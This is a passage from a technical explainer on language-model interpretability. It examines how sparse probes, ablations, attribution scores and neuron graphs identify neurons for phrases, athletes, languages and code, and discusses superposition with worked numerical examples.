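How the probe is trained also affects the balance between precision and recall. The study weighted the two classes equally, so in the language data, where 11% of the examples are positive, missing a positive example is penalized about eight times as heavily as wrongly accepting a negative one. This encourages a low threshold, which raises recall and lowers precision. A neuron might therefore look broader than the label partly because the threshold is low. Plotting precision and recall at many thresholds would show whether a stricter one removes the false positives.

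### The title neuron

Gurnee and colleagues searched for a neuron that responds to the titles of scientific papers and found one with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted its activations in the papers themselves, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles.

The neuron scored highly because the negative examples were random tokens from outside the title. Suppose it fires on all 10 title tokens and all 12 section-title tokens in a 1,024-token extract. A test set might contain 26 title tokens and 74 random others, about the proportion in the study's LaTeX data. On average, fewer than one of those 74 would be from a section title, so the neuron would have an F1 of about 0.98, even though only 45% of its activations in the extract were on the title. If half of the negative examples came from section titles instead, its F1 would drop to about 0.58.

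Ordinary text contains many rare patterns that a neuron could confuse with the feature, but each appears in so few randomly chosen negatives that it barely affects the score. Including negatives that resemble the feature can help, but the researcher must guess what else the neuron might respond to. In this case, looking through the neuron's activations outside titles was enough to find out.

### Neurons for sports rather than athletes

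The choice of negative examples can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that encodes politicians. A probe cannot distinguish such a neuron from one for politics in general if all the examples are names, or from one for people if the negatives are random tokens.

Their search for athletes had the first of these weaknesses. It used the names of players in five sports, so a probe for hockey players only had to separate them from players of the other four sports. The search found neurons that responded to the players of particular sports. To see what else these neurons responded to, the researchers took each token in the vocabulary and averaged each neuron's activation over all the token's occurrences in a large body of text. Most of the neurons responded to the general vocabulary of their sport, including players'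 names, but the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Using only surname tokens did not prevent this. Each name came at the end of a longer text, so attention could have carried information about the sport from earlier words to the surname. A neuron that encodes the article's topic would then look like one that encodes the person. Placing the same names in neutral sentences would help distinguish the two, although rare names might then give the model too little information.

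### Superposition or composition

Sometimes a probe with several neurons identifies a feature well when no single neuron does. This can happen because the feature is in superposition, spread over polysemantic neurons that also encode other features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it can also happen through composition, in which the label combines several features that each have their own neuron.

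The label could be a union of narrower features. If a layer has one neuron for each of five sports, each neuron fires on only some of the athletes, but a probe that adds up all five detects them all. The label could also be an intersection of broader features. The study found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three such neurons, each of which also fires on many people outside the category. If each has activation 1 when its own property is present, the sum reaches 3 only for a living female soccer player, so a threshold of 2.5 identifies her. The three polysemantic neurons for "social security" in the earlier example work the same way.

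Checking which neurons are active together can rule out a union, because in a union only one of the sports neurons should fire for each athlete. It can't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because several neurons fire at once in both cases. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to look at what else each neuron fires on. A gender neuron should fire on women of every profession, while a polysemantic neuron should fire on unrelated things.

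Checking whether neurons fire together requires activations from individual tokens, because averages don't preserve which neurons fired on the same token. Each probe also covers only one layer, so it misses combinations of neurons from different layers.

A large k is even harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, using true and false completions of factual sentences. Sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect the probe detected signs of an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself.

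### Neurons that the model may not need

Even a neuron that matches its label perfectly may have little effect on the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave models a few worked examples and had them classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. They then ablated individual neurons that the probes had linked to these facts, which changed the answers very little.

They suggest that the model may have worked out the fact earlier, so that the neuron merely responds to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss. The result for athletes suggests that some of these neurons may instead represent something related to the fact, such as the subject of the article. Ablating neurons one at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

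Ablation can also miss neurons that matter. When Antverg and Belinkov set the 50 top-ranked values for Spanish gender to zero in an early layer, BERT's error rate in reproducing the words of a sentence was only 1%. When they instead pushed the same values towards the average for the opposite gender, the error rate was 49%. In 37% of all cases, BERT produced the right word in the opposite gender, as intended. They pushed the values by up to eight times the difference between the two averages, so the result shows that these values can control gender, but not how much they normally contribute.

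This result used the mean-difference ranking, which is based on the same score as the sparse-probing filter. Of the three rankings, it was usually the worst at prediction, but in most BERT cases it was the best at finding values that changed the output as intended.

A neuron's output weights provide a check that takes less computation. Multiplying its output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions shows which next tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence, and found that these neurons make most capitalised tokens more likely and most other tokens less likely. The calculation leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so it is less informative for neurons early in the model.

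### Selecting neurons by their effect on the output

Another approach is to search for influential neurons from the start. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, do this by giving each neuron an attribution score like the ones for connections in a circuit. The score estimates how much the neuron contributes to a chosen output, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is".

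The ordinary derivative can be a poor guide to a neuron's effect on a deep model's output because the computation is so nonlinear. The RelP method runs the model normally but treats the attention weights, the rescaling before each layer and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants when it calculates derivatives. It then scores every neuron in one backward pass through the model. Integrated gradients, an older method, needed ten passes in the version used for comparison.

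Gated MLPs need a further correction because they multiply two signals that both depend on the input. If the signals are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each signal by the output's derivative with respect to that signal and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the derivatives so that the total is 6.

The paper's main claim is that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Some of the earlier pessimism about neurons may have arisen because previous comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which combines its neurons, rather than the neurons themselves. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons.

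The method scores each neuron separately at every token position, so it can show where a neuron matters. In phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model continues with "have", one neuron in layer 19 scored 0.15 at the first noun, 0.04 at the preposition and 0.09 at the last noun. Arora and colleagues found that this neuron becomes negative on plural subjects, so the maximum rule could miss it. At the last noun, most of the highest-scoring neurons were in much later layers, which help produce the right verb form.

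To compare neurons across many inputs, the researchers again aggregate scores. In a study of 10,000 addition problems, they added up each neuron's scores over all the tokens in a problem and tested whether the total predicted a property of the answer. One neuron's totals almost perfectly separated answers ending in 2 from all others, with an AUROC of 0.998. This method is similar to a one-neuron probe, but it uses the neuron's estimated contribution to the answer instead of its activation. Positive and negative scores at different positions can still cancel in the total.

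Attribution scores are estimates, so Arora and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. In most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Probing could have shown that this neuron is active when a question concerns capitals, but not that the answer depends on it.

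For the agreement task, they also ablated whole groups of neurons, which is a better test when several neurons carry the same information. Ablating groups of gender or occupation neurons could show whether redundancy explains why ablating single neurons failed.

Probing has some advantages over attribution. Arora and colleagues had to exclude 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every circuit, at many token positions, whatever the task. Mean difference would normally give such neurons a low score, since they are active whether or not the feature is present. A probe also doesn't need a particular output to explain, whereas attribution needs one even for a French passage, where there is no obvious choice. A French neuron might slightly improve the prediction of hundreds of different tokens, so a researcher would have to calculate its effect on each prediction and then decide how to combine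 these effects.

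## Neurons that detect two-word phrases

Two-word phrases are the simplest multi-token features to search for. A researcher can read the activations at the second word without averaging, and can tell from the text alone whether the phrase is there. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 such phrases. Many individual neurons detected their phrase almost perfectly in the test, but they also respond to unrelated phrases that the test left out.

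### A test that neither word can pass alone

The researchers started with the thousand most common pairs of alphabetical tokens in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They kept only pairs in which each word predicts the other less than 30% of the time. This rules out pairs such as "Los Angeles", because "Los" nearly always comes before "Angeles". They then chose by hand the pairs whose words mean something different together than apart.

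For each phrase, they planned 10,000 extracts of 24 tokens. For "social security", the extracts end like this:

| Last two words | Example | Extracts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase | social security | 2,000 | Positive |
| Same first word, different second word | social media | 4,000 | Negative |
| Different first word, same second word | national security | 4,000 | Negative |

The finished dataset has 167,959 extracts instead of 210,000, probably because the source text didn't contain enough examples for every phrase.

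The probe uses only the activations at the last token. A neuron that fires on "security" regardless of the previous token would fire on all 2,000 positives but also on 4,000 negatives, so its precision would be one third and its F1 would be 0.50. A neuron that fires whenever the previous token was "social" would get the same score. A single neuron can get an F1 close to 1 only if its activation depends on both words together.

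A probe with two neurons can detect a phrase that neither neuron detects alone. It can add a neuron for "the previous token is 'social'" to a neuron for "this token is 'security'". The sum is 2 for the phrase and 1 for either kind of negative. Some neurons do respond to the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports one that fires almost only when the previous token contains a comma. A high score with one neuron is therefore better evidence that the model has combined the words than a high score with several.

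No neuron in layer 0 of a Pythia model can pass. Pythia models use parallel attention, in which a layer's attention and MLP receive the same input, whereas in many other transformers the MLP receives the residual stream after that layer's attention has added its output. Pythia's layer-0 MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding, and its neurons have identical activations on "security" in "social security" and "national security". With the planned numbers of extracts, a layer-0 neuron can reach an F1 of at most 0.50. Layer 1 is the first layer whose neurons can respond to the pair.

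### What else the neurons respond to

For each of the 21 phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the negative examples. But the same neurons responded to a huge range of unrelated phrases in a much larger and more varied sample of text.

The main example is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model. It fires on "factors" in "prime factors", but also on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant", and on many other sequences. Its activity alone therefore doesn't give later layers enough information to identify which of these phrases the text contains.

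The test missed this because its negative examples all share a word with the phrase. They can show whether a neuron confuses "prime factors" with "prime minister" or "risk factors", but they never include "International Coven". All the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision, as expected if they respond to more than their phrase, though the balanced class weights also favour that pattern.

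Looking at a neuron's strongest activations doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers studied this neuron on 300 million tokens of test data, but on 10 billion tokens of training data, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only those 20 examples would probably call it a German neuron and miss its response to "prime factors".

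The researchers also show similar behaviour in neuron 0 of layer 1 in all seven models. This is simply the first neuron in its layer, which suggests they didn't have to search hard for polysemantic examples.

### Adding up three neurons

If a neuron fires on hundreds of phrases, a later layer can't identify any one of them from that neuron alone. Gurnee and colleagues show how several polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase. They picked three neurons from the same layer that fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

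In the earlier example with three such neurons, every activation was 1. The sum also works when each neuron is more active on some other phrase than on "social security", as in these invented numbers:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| living room | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| side effects | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
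| national security | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each of the three neurons activates most strongly on some phrase other than "social security". Their summed activation is still highest for "social security", because no other phrase strongly activates more than one of them. A threshold of 5.5 on the sum separates "social security" from everything else.

A neuron that responds to "social" or "security" alone would have fired on the one-word negatives, so the two-neuron shortcut doesn't explain this result. The comparison is also harder than the original test because it includes unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues give similar examples for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3 of the one-billion-parameter model. They believe they were the first to show neurons in superposition in a real language model.

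The examples show phrases sharing neurons, but 21 phrases are far too few to show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For that claim, the researchers point to the very large number of names, phrases and facts in internet text that models handle correctly. The argument is plausible, but nobody counted the features in a layer.

The sum also fits Busigin and Pinter's view that a word's representation builds up from partial contributions. Their experiments didn't cover individual neurons, but these examples show what such contributions could look like.

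### Why phrases can share neurons

A simple count shows how much a layer could gain from sharing. Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons. With one neuron per phrase, it could detect 2,048 phrases. Now suppose each phrase activates three neurons, and any two phrases have at most one neuron in common. A pair of neurons can then belong to only one phrase, and each phrase uses up three pairs, so the limit is roughly

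(2,048 × 2,047 / 2) / 3 ≈ 699,000

phrases. Each neuron would respond to about 1,000 of them. The wrong phrase would activate at most one of the three neurons for the right one, and the sum would still separate them if all activations were of similar size. Real activations vary, so the true limit is lower, but it could still be far above 2,048.

The scheme would fail if several phrases were present at the same token, because their activations would add up. For example, "prime factors", "living room" and "side effects" together would activate all three neurons in the table, for a total of 12. This can't happen with two-token phrases, because only one can end at any given token. But phrases of different lengths can end at the same token, as "public high school" and "high school" do.

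Gurnee and colleagues explain the advantage by distinguishing two kinds of interference. Suppose two features, A and B, have directions that overlap by half, and a neuron reads off the strength of A:

| Features present | Reading r | ReLU(2r − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 2 |

In alternating interference, B is present without A and looks like a weak A. A ReLU with a negative bias removes this error, as the third row shows. In simultaneous interference, both are present and A appears stronger than it is. A single ReLU can't easily fix this, because it would have to give the same output for 1 and 1.5 but zero for 0.5.

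If two independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one is present on about 2% of tokens and both on only 0.01%. Rare features therefore seldom cause the harder kind of interference, and phrases of equal length never cause it.

A phrase is also either present or absent, which leaves a clear gap between the two. For a feature that varies in degree, a weak true signal can look the same as interference from a strong unrelated feature. Gurnee and colleagues cite toy models that fit at most about five continuous features into two dimensions, but many more binary ones. The binary features were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison doesn't show which property made the difference.

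### Packing features around a circle

An appendix to the 2023 paper works out an idealised case in which any number of mutually exclusive features fit into two dimensions without error. The features are the corners of a regular polygon. Feature i gets the vector

w_i = α (cos(2πi/n), sin(2πi/n))

where n is the number of features and α is the radius of the circle. When feature i is present, the model stores w_i. To read the features back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with each w_j, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU:

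output_j = ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

The output should be 1 for the true feature and 0 for all the others. The nearest neighbours are the hardest to exclude, since their vectors point in the most similar directions. Two conditions are enough:

α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With five features, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, and cos 72° is 0.309. The squared radius is therefore 1/0.691 = 1.447, and the bias is −1.447 × 0.309 = −0.447. Suppose feature 1 is present:

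| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Dot product | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.447 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The model recovers all five features exactly from only two stored numbers. This is the same pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned, but with weights worked out by hand.

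More features need a larger radius and a more negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues multiply the bias by the length of the weight vector to get a single measure of this pattern, and print the result as

cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This appears to be a slip, because the expression equals the bias alone. For n = 5 it gives −0.447, whereas multiplying the bias by the radius of 1.203 gives −0.538. The correct product is

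b α = −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))^(3/2)

| Features | Squared radius | Bias | Bias × radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 5.24 | −4.24 | −9.69 |
| 20 | 20.43 | −19.43 | −87.8 |

Both versions fall steadily as n grows, so the slip doesn't affect the prediction that more superposition goes with large weights and strongly negative biases.

The table also suggests why a real model couldn't pack in unlimited features this way. The true feature's dot product is always exactly 1 higher than its neighbours', but the dot products themselves grow as features are added. With 100 features the radius is about 22.5, so an error of 0.05 in the stored vector can shift an output by about 1.1, enough to confuse neighbouring features.

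### What the weights of early layers show

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector in all seven models. The early layers stood out for their large weights and negative biases, as expected from the circle. From this result and the toy models, they conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

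The circle is a way to store features in the residual stream and recover them with one ReLU per feature. It has as many neurons as features, so it isn't an example of neurons in superposition, which the phrase experiments study. The researchers expect the same method of removing interference to work when there are fewer neurons than features, but they don't derive this result. They also acknowledge that something else could cause the pattern in the weights.

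Phrase detection itself is one possible explanation for the negative biases. The neuron in the appendix example, which computes ReLU(x + y − 1), has two input weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the product of its input weight norm and bias is −1.41. For a three-word version, ReLU(x + y + z − 2), the product is −3.46. Neither neuron involves superposition. If early layers contain many neurons that combine tokens into phrases, those neurons would tend to have negative biases whether or not they are shared between features.

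Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues provide another reason for caution. They compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights, and looked for neurons with close counterparts in the other models. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had such counterparts by their standard. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and they activated rarely but strongly, as expected of monosemantic neurons. They also tended to have larger weights and more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer.

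The two findings can both be true, since one compares layers and the other compares neurons within a layer. But a negative bias mainly keeps a neuron inactive most of the time, which helps both a neuron that detects a single rare feature and one that must ignore interference. The weights are consistent with more superposition in early layers, but they wouldn't be convincing evidence of it without the examples of polysemantic neurons.

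### Neurons compared with random directions

If the model stored phrases in arbitrary directions, individual neurons would still look polysemantic, and summing a few would still help. Gurnee and colleagues tested this possibility in layers 1 to 4 of the one-billion-parameter model. They multiplied the table of activations by a matrix of random numbers, so that each new column was a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. For each phrase, they took the 100 columns with the largest mean difference, trained a probe on each one alone, and kept the best 50. They averaged the results over five random matrices, and applied the same selection and training to the actual neurons for comparison.

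The actual neurons predicted the phrases better. Usually one to five scored clearly higher than the rest, but all 50 had high scores. This resembles the toy models, in which a feature had one main neuron and a tail of less important ones.

The tail may be useful to the model. A probe only needs to separate a phrase from everything else, but a later layer also benefits from a wide gap between the weakest activation on the phrase and the strongest activation on anything else. More neurons could widen this gap even after classification is perfect. To check for this, the researchers measured the probe's loss, which keeps falling as its predictions become more confident. The loss fell steadily as they added neurons, then stopped improving at a fairly distinct point, which they suggest might indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase.

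They also point out that this is an easy classification task. The probe only has to distinguish the phrase from pairs that share one of its words, and the surrounding text can indicate which it is. An extract ending in "social security" is more likely to be about pensions than one ending in "national security", so any direction that tracks the topic will classify some extracts correctly. This probably helps the random mixtures, in which case the comparison understates how closely phrases align with neurons.

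### Neurons reserved for one word or phrase

Starting from a list of phrases doesn't show what most neurons in the layer do. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) started from the neurons instead, studying OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is inactive exactly when its activation is zero. For each neuron, they recorded which tokens, pairs or triples it was active on, then found the smallest number of these that accounted for at least 95% of its activity.

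They call a neuron a token detector if it meets three conditions:

1. No more than five different tokens account for at least 95% of its activity.
2. It is active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears. Tokens that fail this condition don't count.
3. The tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of its activity.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Different layers mostly cover different words, so although each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, together they cover more than 10,000.

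For three-token sequences, the rule allows up to 50 different triples per neuron. Larger models again have more detectors, and the number of triples covered jumps at 30 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, found that sparse probes for their two-word phrases worked about equally well from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These results may be compatible, because even a small model can have neurons for 21 very common phrases, while a much larger one can add detectors for rarer sequences that the probes didn't test.

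The count of triple detectors may be too high, however. The measurements used a little over five million tokens. If a neuron responds to a rare word that appears 40 times in that text, always after different words, it is active on 40 triples and meets every condition, even though the earlier words don't affect it. A small sample can also miss other triggers, and the conditions allow 5% of a neuron's activity to come from anything.

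The two papers disagree more fundamentally about early layers. Voita and colleagues argue that these layers handle simple patterns, which are few enough that a large model can give some of them their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that common phrases are so numerous that they have to share neurons in early layers. The data are consistent with both views. Each layer of the largest OPT model has more than 35,000 neurons, so the 5,351 token detectors across the whole model are a small minority. And a neuron like 70M.L1.N111 would fail the detector test because it responds to too many sequences, so a search for detectors would not show that it helps to represent "prime factors".

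Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. This is harder to fit with superposition, because if neurons were so scarce that phrases had to share them, the model would not be expected to leave most of a layer unused. Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Others may have become stuck during training, because a ReLU neuron that is never active gets no signal that would change its weights. In that case the model isn't using its full capacity, and the number of neurons in a layer is a poor guide to how much its features need to share them.

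This approach also shows how the neurons affect the model's output, whereas a phrase probe reads activations and ignores output weights. Voita and colleagues compared each token detector's output vector with the vocabulary and found that it often raises the probability of plausible next tokens and lowers that of the token that triggered it. For example, the detector for "school" promotes "district" and suppresses "school". More than 80% of token detectors have outputs that point away from their triggers. This suppression resembles the erasure that Feucht and colleagues observed at the ends of names, but it can't fully explain it, because token detectors fire on a token regardless of what precedes it, while erasure is specific to the last token of a name or a multi-token word.

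### Tracing which earlier tokens matter

Counting triples can't show whether a neuron needs all three tokens or only the last. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, test this by changing the text. Their method begins with a neuron's strongest activations and has four steps:

1. Find the token with the highest activation, and keep only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half of that activation.
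2. Replace each remaining earlier token with a blank, one at a time, and measure how much the activation drops.
3. Replace the important tokens with likely alternatives from a small BERT-style model, and keep the variants on which the neuron still reaches at least half its activation.
4. Combine the results into a graph, in which each path leads from the required earlier tokens to the token on which the neuron fires.

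The importance of an earlier token is

importance = 1 − (activation with the token blanked) / (original activation)

If blanking "social" reduces the activation at "security" from 4 to 1, the importance of "social" is 0.75. The fraction is upside down in the paper, which would give −3, but the paper's description makes the intended meaning clear.

The researchers built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one modest GPU. They used half of each neuron's 20 strongest examples to build its graph and the other half to test whether the graph predicted where the neuron would fire. They compared it with two lookup tables, one listing single tokens on which the neuron had fired and one that also required the five preceding tokens to match. These are the average F1 scores:

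| Layer | Graph | Single token | Token and five before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The single-token table has a recall of 0.90 in layer 1 but a precision of only 0.36. The table usually contains the token the neuron fires on, but the neuron often doesn't fire when that token appears elsewhere. Many neurons in this layer therefore seem to depend on earlier tokens too. Requiring an exact match of five tokens raises precision to 0.96 but lowers recall to 0.14. The graph does better because it keeps only the earlier tokens that affect whether the neuron fires.

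Some of these neurons would be almost impossible to find with a dataset of two-word phrases, because it has no label for what they detect. One in layer 4 responds to text that begins "category: reptiles" and later contains "idae", the ending of family names such as "Gekkonidae", with a variable distance between the two. Another fires on repeated sequences, whatever the words are. The graph can also show that a neuron is polysemantic without anyone having to guess its other triggers. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, for phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish.

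The method starts from the 20 examples that activate a neuron most strongly, so it can still miss what the neuron does at moderate strength. For 70M.L1.N111, most of the graph would probably be about German words. Foote and colleagues tested the method on a model with an activation function designed to make neurons more monosemantic, and they expect it to capture less of what neurons do in ordinary models. The method matches exact tokens, which explains some of the decline in later layers, where neurons respond to broader ideas that many words can express.

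### Splitting a neuron's description

Describing neurons in words avoids the need for exact matches, but a single description tends to blur a neuron's separate triggers together. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write a separate description for each trigger. GPT-4o first drafts a broad description from the texts that activate the neuron most, then splits it into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and one from each group becomes an explanation. GPT-4o then rewrites each explanation up to five times, while another model uses it to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

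The study covered 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. On average, the method found 4.5 to 5.5 groups of conditions per neuron in Llama, but 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two models. Rewriting the explanations raised the average score in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama.

One Llama neuron responds to names made of words run together, such as "RealEstate", "NewYork" and "homedepot". A dataset of ordinary two-word phrases would be unlikely to reveal this, because the neuron's response depends on how the words are joined as well as which words they are.

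The same example shows that the number of groups can exceed the number of unrelated meanings. The method gives this neuron three explanations: distinctive parts of compound words in domain names, brand names that blend two words, and words joined in the style of programming code. All three could describe one feature. Another neuron's explanations are the town of Rolla, towns known for particular institutions, and towns in general, with each category including the one before it. By the standard of the cutlery neuron described earlier, neither neuron is clearly polysemantic. The gap between Llama and the other models might reflect real differences between their neurons, or only how GPT-4o worded its first drafts.

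Liu and colleagues also chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often. A neuron that fires only on "social security" is rarely active, so this choice would leave out the kind of dedicated phrase detector that Voita and colleagues counted. The average scores were between 0.39 and 0.66, which leaves much of the neurons' activity unexplained. The method is better suited to suggesting further triggers for a neuron that a probe has already found than to listing everything the neuron detects.

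## Neurons that track the language or type of a passage

A phrase such as "social security" is complete at one token, while a passage in French stays French for hundreds of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues expected models to store these features differently. Phrases can share neurons with little interference because they rarely occur together. Sharing a neuron would cause more interference for the language of a passage, which is present alongside the passage's subject, style and every phrase in it. Language also affects almost every prediction, which could justify a dedicated neuron. The researchers call neurons for such features context neurons.

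### From passage averages back to single tokens

The search used three collections of 512-token texts. The first had 28,084 extracts in nine languages from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The second had 5,397 GitHub source files in nine programming or markup languages. The third had 8,413 texts from nine parts of the Pile, including patents, Wikipedia and Enron emails. For each feature, the researchers trained one-neuron probes on the neuron's average activation over each passage.

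This search found neurons for French, Go code and US patents, among others. The "French" neuron could still have responded only to French nouns, so the researchers then recorded each chosen neuron's activation at every token, inside and outside its context. A noun neuron would be inactive on most French tokens, but the context neurons were active on tokens throughout their context and on few others, which rules out the noun explanation.

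Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model (1B.L6.N3108) is active on it only in Go code. The token is identical in every language, so the difference must come from the text before it. This suggests that context neurons help the model distinguish different uses of a token. "Die", for example, is a verb in English and an article in German, and very different words follow it in the two languages.

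The per-token check can't rule out a rare, unrelated trigger. Suppose the French neuron also had activation 4 on "factors" after "prime", and 5 of the sample's 1,000 occurrences of "factors" followed "prime". The neuron's average activation on "factors" would be only 0.02. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations in texts where French is unlikely to appear. They think their context neurons are monosemantic, but say this is extremely difficult to prove.

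### What else could separate the texts

The Europarl extracts all have a similar style and similar topics, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe might pick up on these instead of the language. A neuron for parliamentary speech in general couldn't identify French, because it would be active in all nine languages, but a neuron for French parliamentary phrases or for a topic more common in French speeches could. Checking individual tokens from the same speeches doesn't solve this, but testing the neuron on French recipes or novels would help. The researchers took a random stretch of each document to reduce the risk that the opening would reveal the speaker's country.

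Source files contain a lot of text that isn't code. Skipping the first 50 tokens removes some of the licence text but not later comments. It also helps little with HTML and XML files, which can contain long stretches of prose. The probes were least accurate on these two file types.

The neurons don't match the labels exactly. Many code neurons are inactive in comments, so they are narrower than the label "Go file". The French neuron is active on French names in text written in other languages, so it is broader than "French text". Neither exception is obviously a mistake, because comments in Go files are usually in English and a French name is a reasonable sign that more French may follow.

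### One neuron's effect in small and large models

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the models use these neurons by ablating them one at a time and measuring the change in loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss rose on the kind of text the neuron tracks and barely changed on other text. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

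The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and removing one had an effect 40 times smaller. With only two models, the similarity between these ratios could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that larger models spread computation over more neurons.

Several neurons could redundantly encode the same information about context. Gurnee and colleagues suggest such redundancy for their neurons on facts about people, but don't test for it in context neurons. A one-neuron probe wouldn't detect it, because the probe selects one good neuron and leaves out the rest.

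A larger model could also have several specialized neurons where a smaller model has one general neuron. The researchers give the example of a small model with one neuron for words in capitals and a larger model with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Similarly, a larger model could have several French neurons that each respond to only some French text.

Ablating the neurons separately and together could distinguish these explanations. If five neurons were interchangeable, removing any one might do no damage, but removing all five might do a lot. If each covered a different part of French, the damage from removing all five would be close to the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

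### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied how the rest of a model uses a context neuron. It focused on neuron 669 in layer 3 of the six-layer, 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A probe on the neuron's individual activation values, rather than passage averages, distinguished German from English Europarl text with an F1 of 0.97. The probe compared German only with English, so this score doesn't show whether the neuron is also active on other languages, such as Dutch.

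Fixing the neuron at its average activation on English text raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10%. The researchers then separated this increase into direct and indirect effects, and found that both were large. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but kept the activations of all later layers at their values from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron unchanged and set the later layers' activations to their values from an ablated run.

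When the neuron is active, it directly makes common German tokens more likely and has almost no direct effect on common English ones.

The German neuron's indirect effect works through neurons in later layers, which detect the beginning of a common German sequence and predict its next token, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens). They tested 189 three-token sequences, placing each after 20 common German tokens in random order so that the model couldn't rely on the meaning of the preceding text. Ablating the German neuron at least doubled the loss on these sequences.

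The researchers selected sequences for which ablation caused a large indirect effect, and they make no claim about how common such sequences are, so German phrases in general may depend less heavily on the neuron. But the experiment does show that a passage-level feature and a phrase-level feature can combine, much as "social" and "security" do.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that this combination reduces interference between phrases that share neurons. For example, the polysemantic neuron 70M.L1.N111 in the same model, which they didn't study, is active on both "prime factors" and "Schönheit". A later neuron that also received the German signal could distinguish the two. They also report that the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons. A search for one neuron per German phrase could therefore fail even though the German neuron is easy to find.

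### How the German circuit forms

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models, called checkpoints, throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could follow the circuit as it formed. Around the tenth checkpoint, the model learned most of the German sequences and developed many neurons that distinguish German from English. At that stage, it could predict the sequences without the German neuron.

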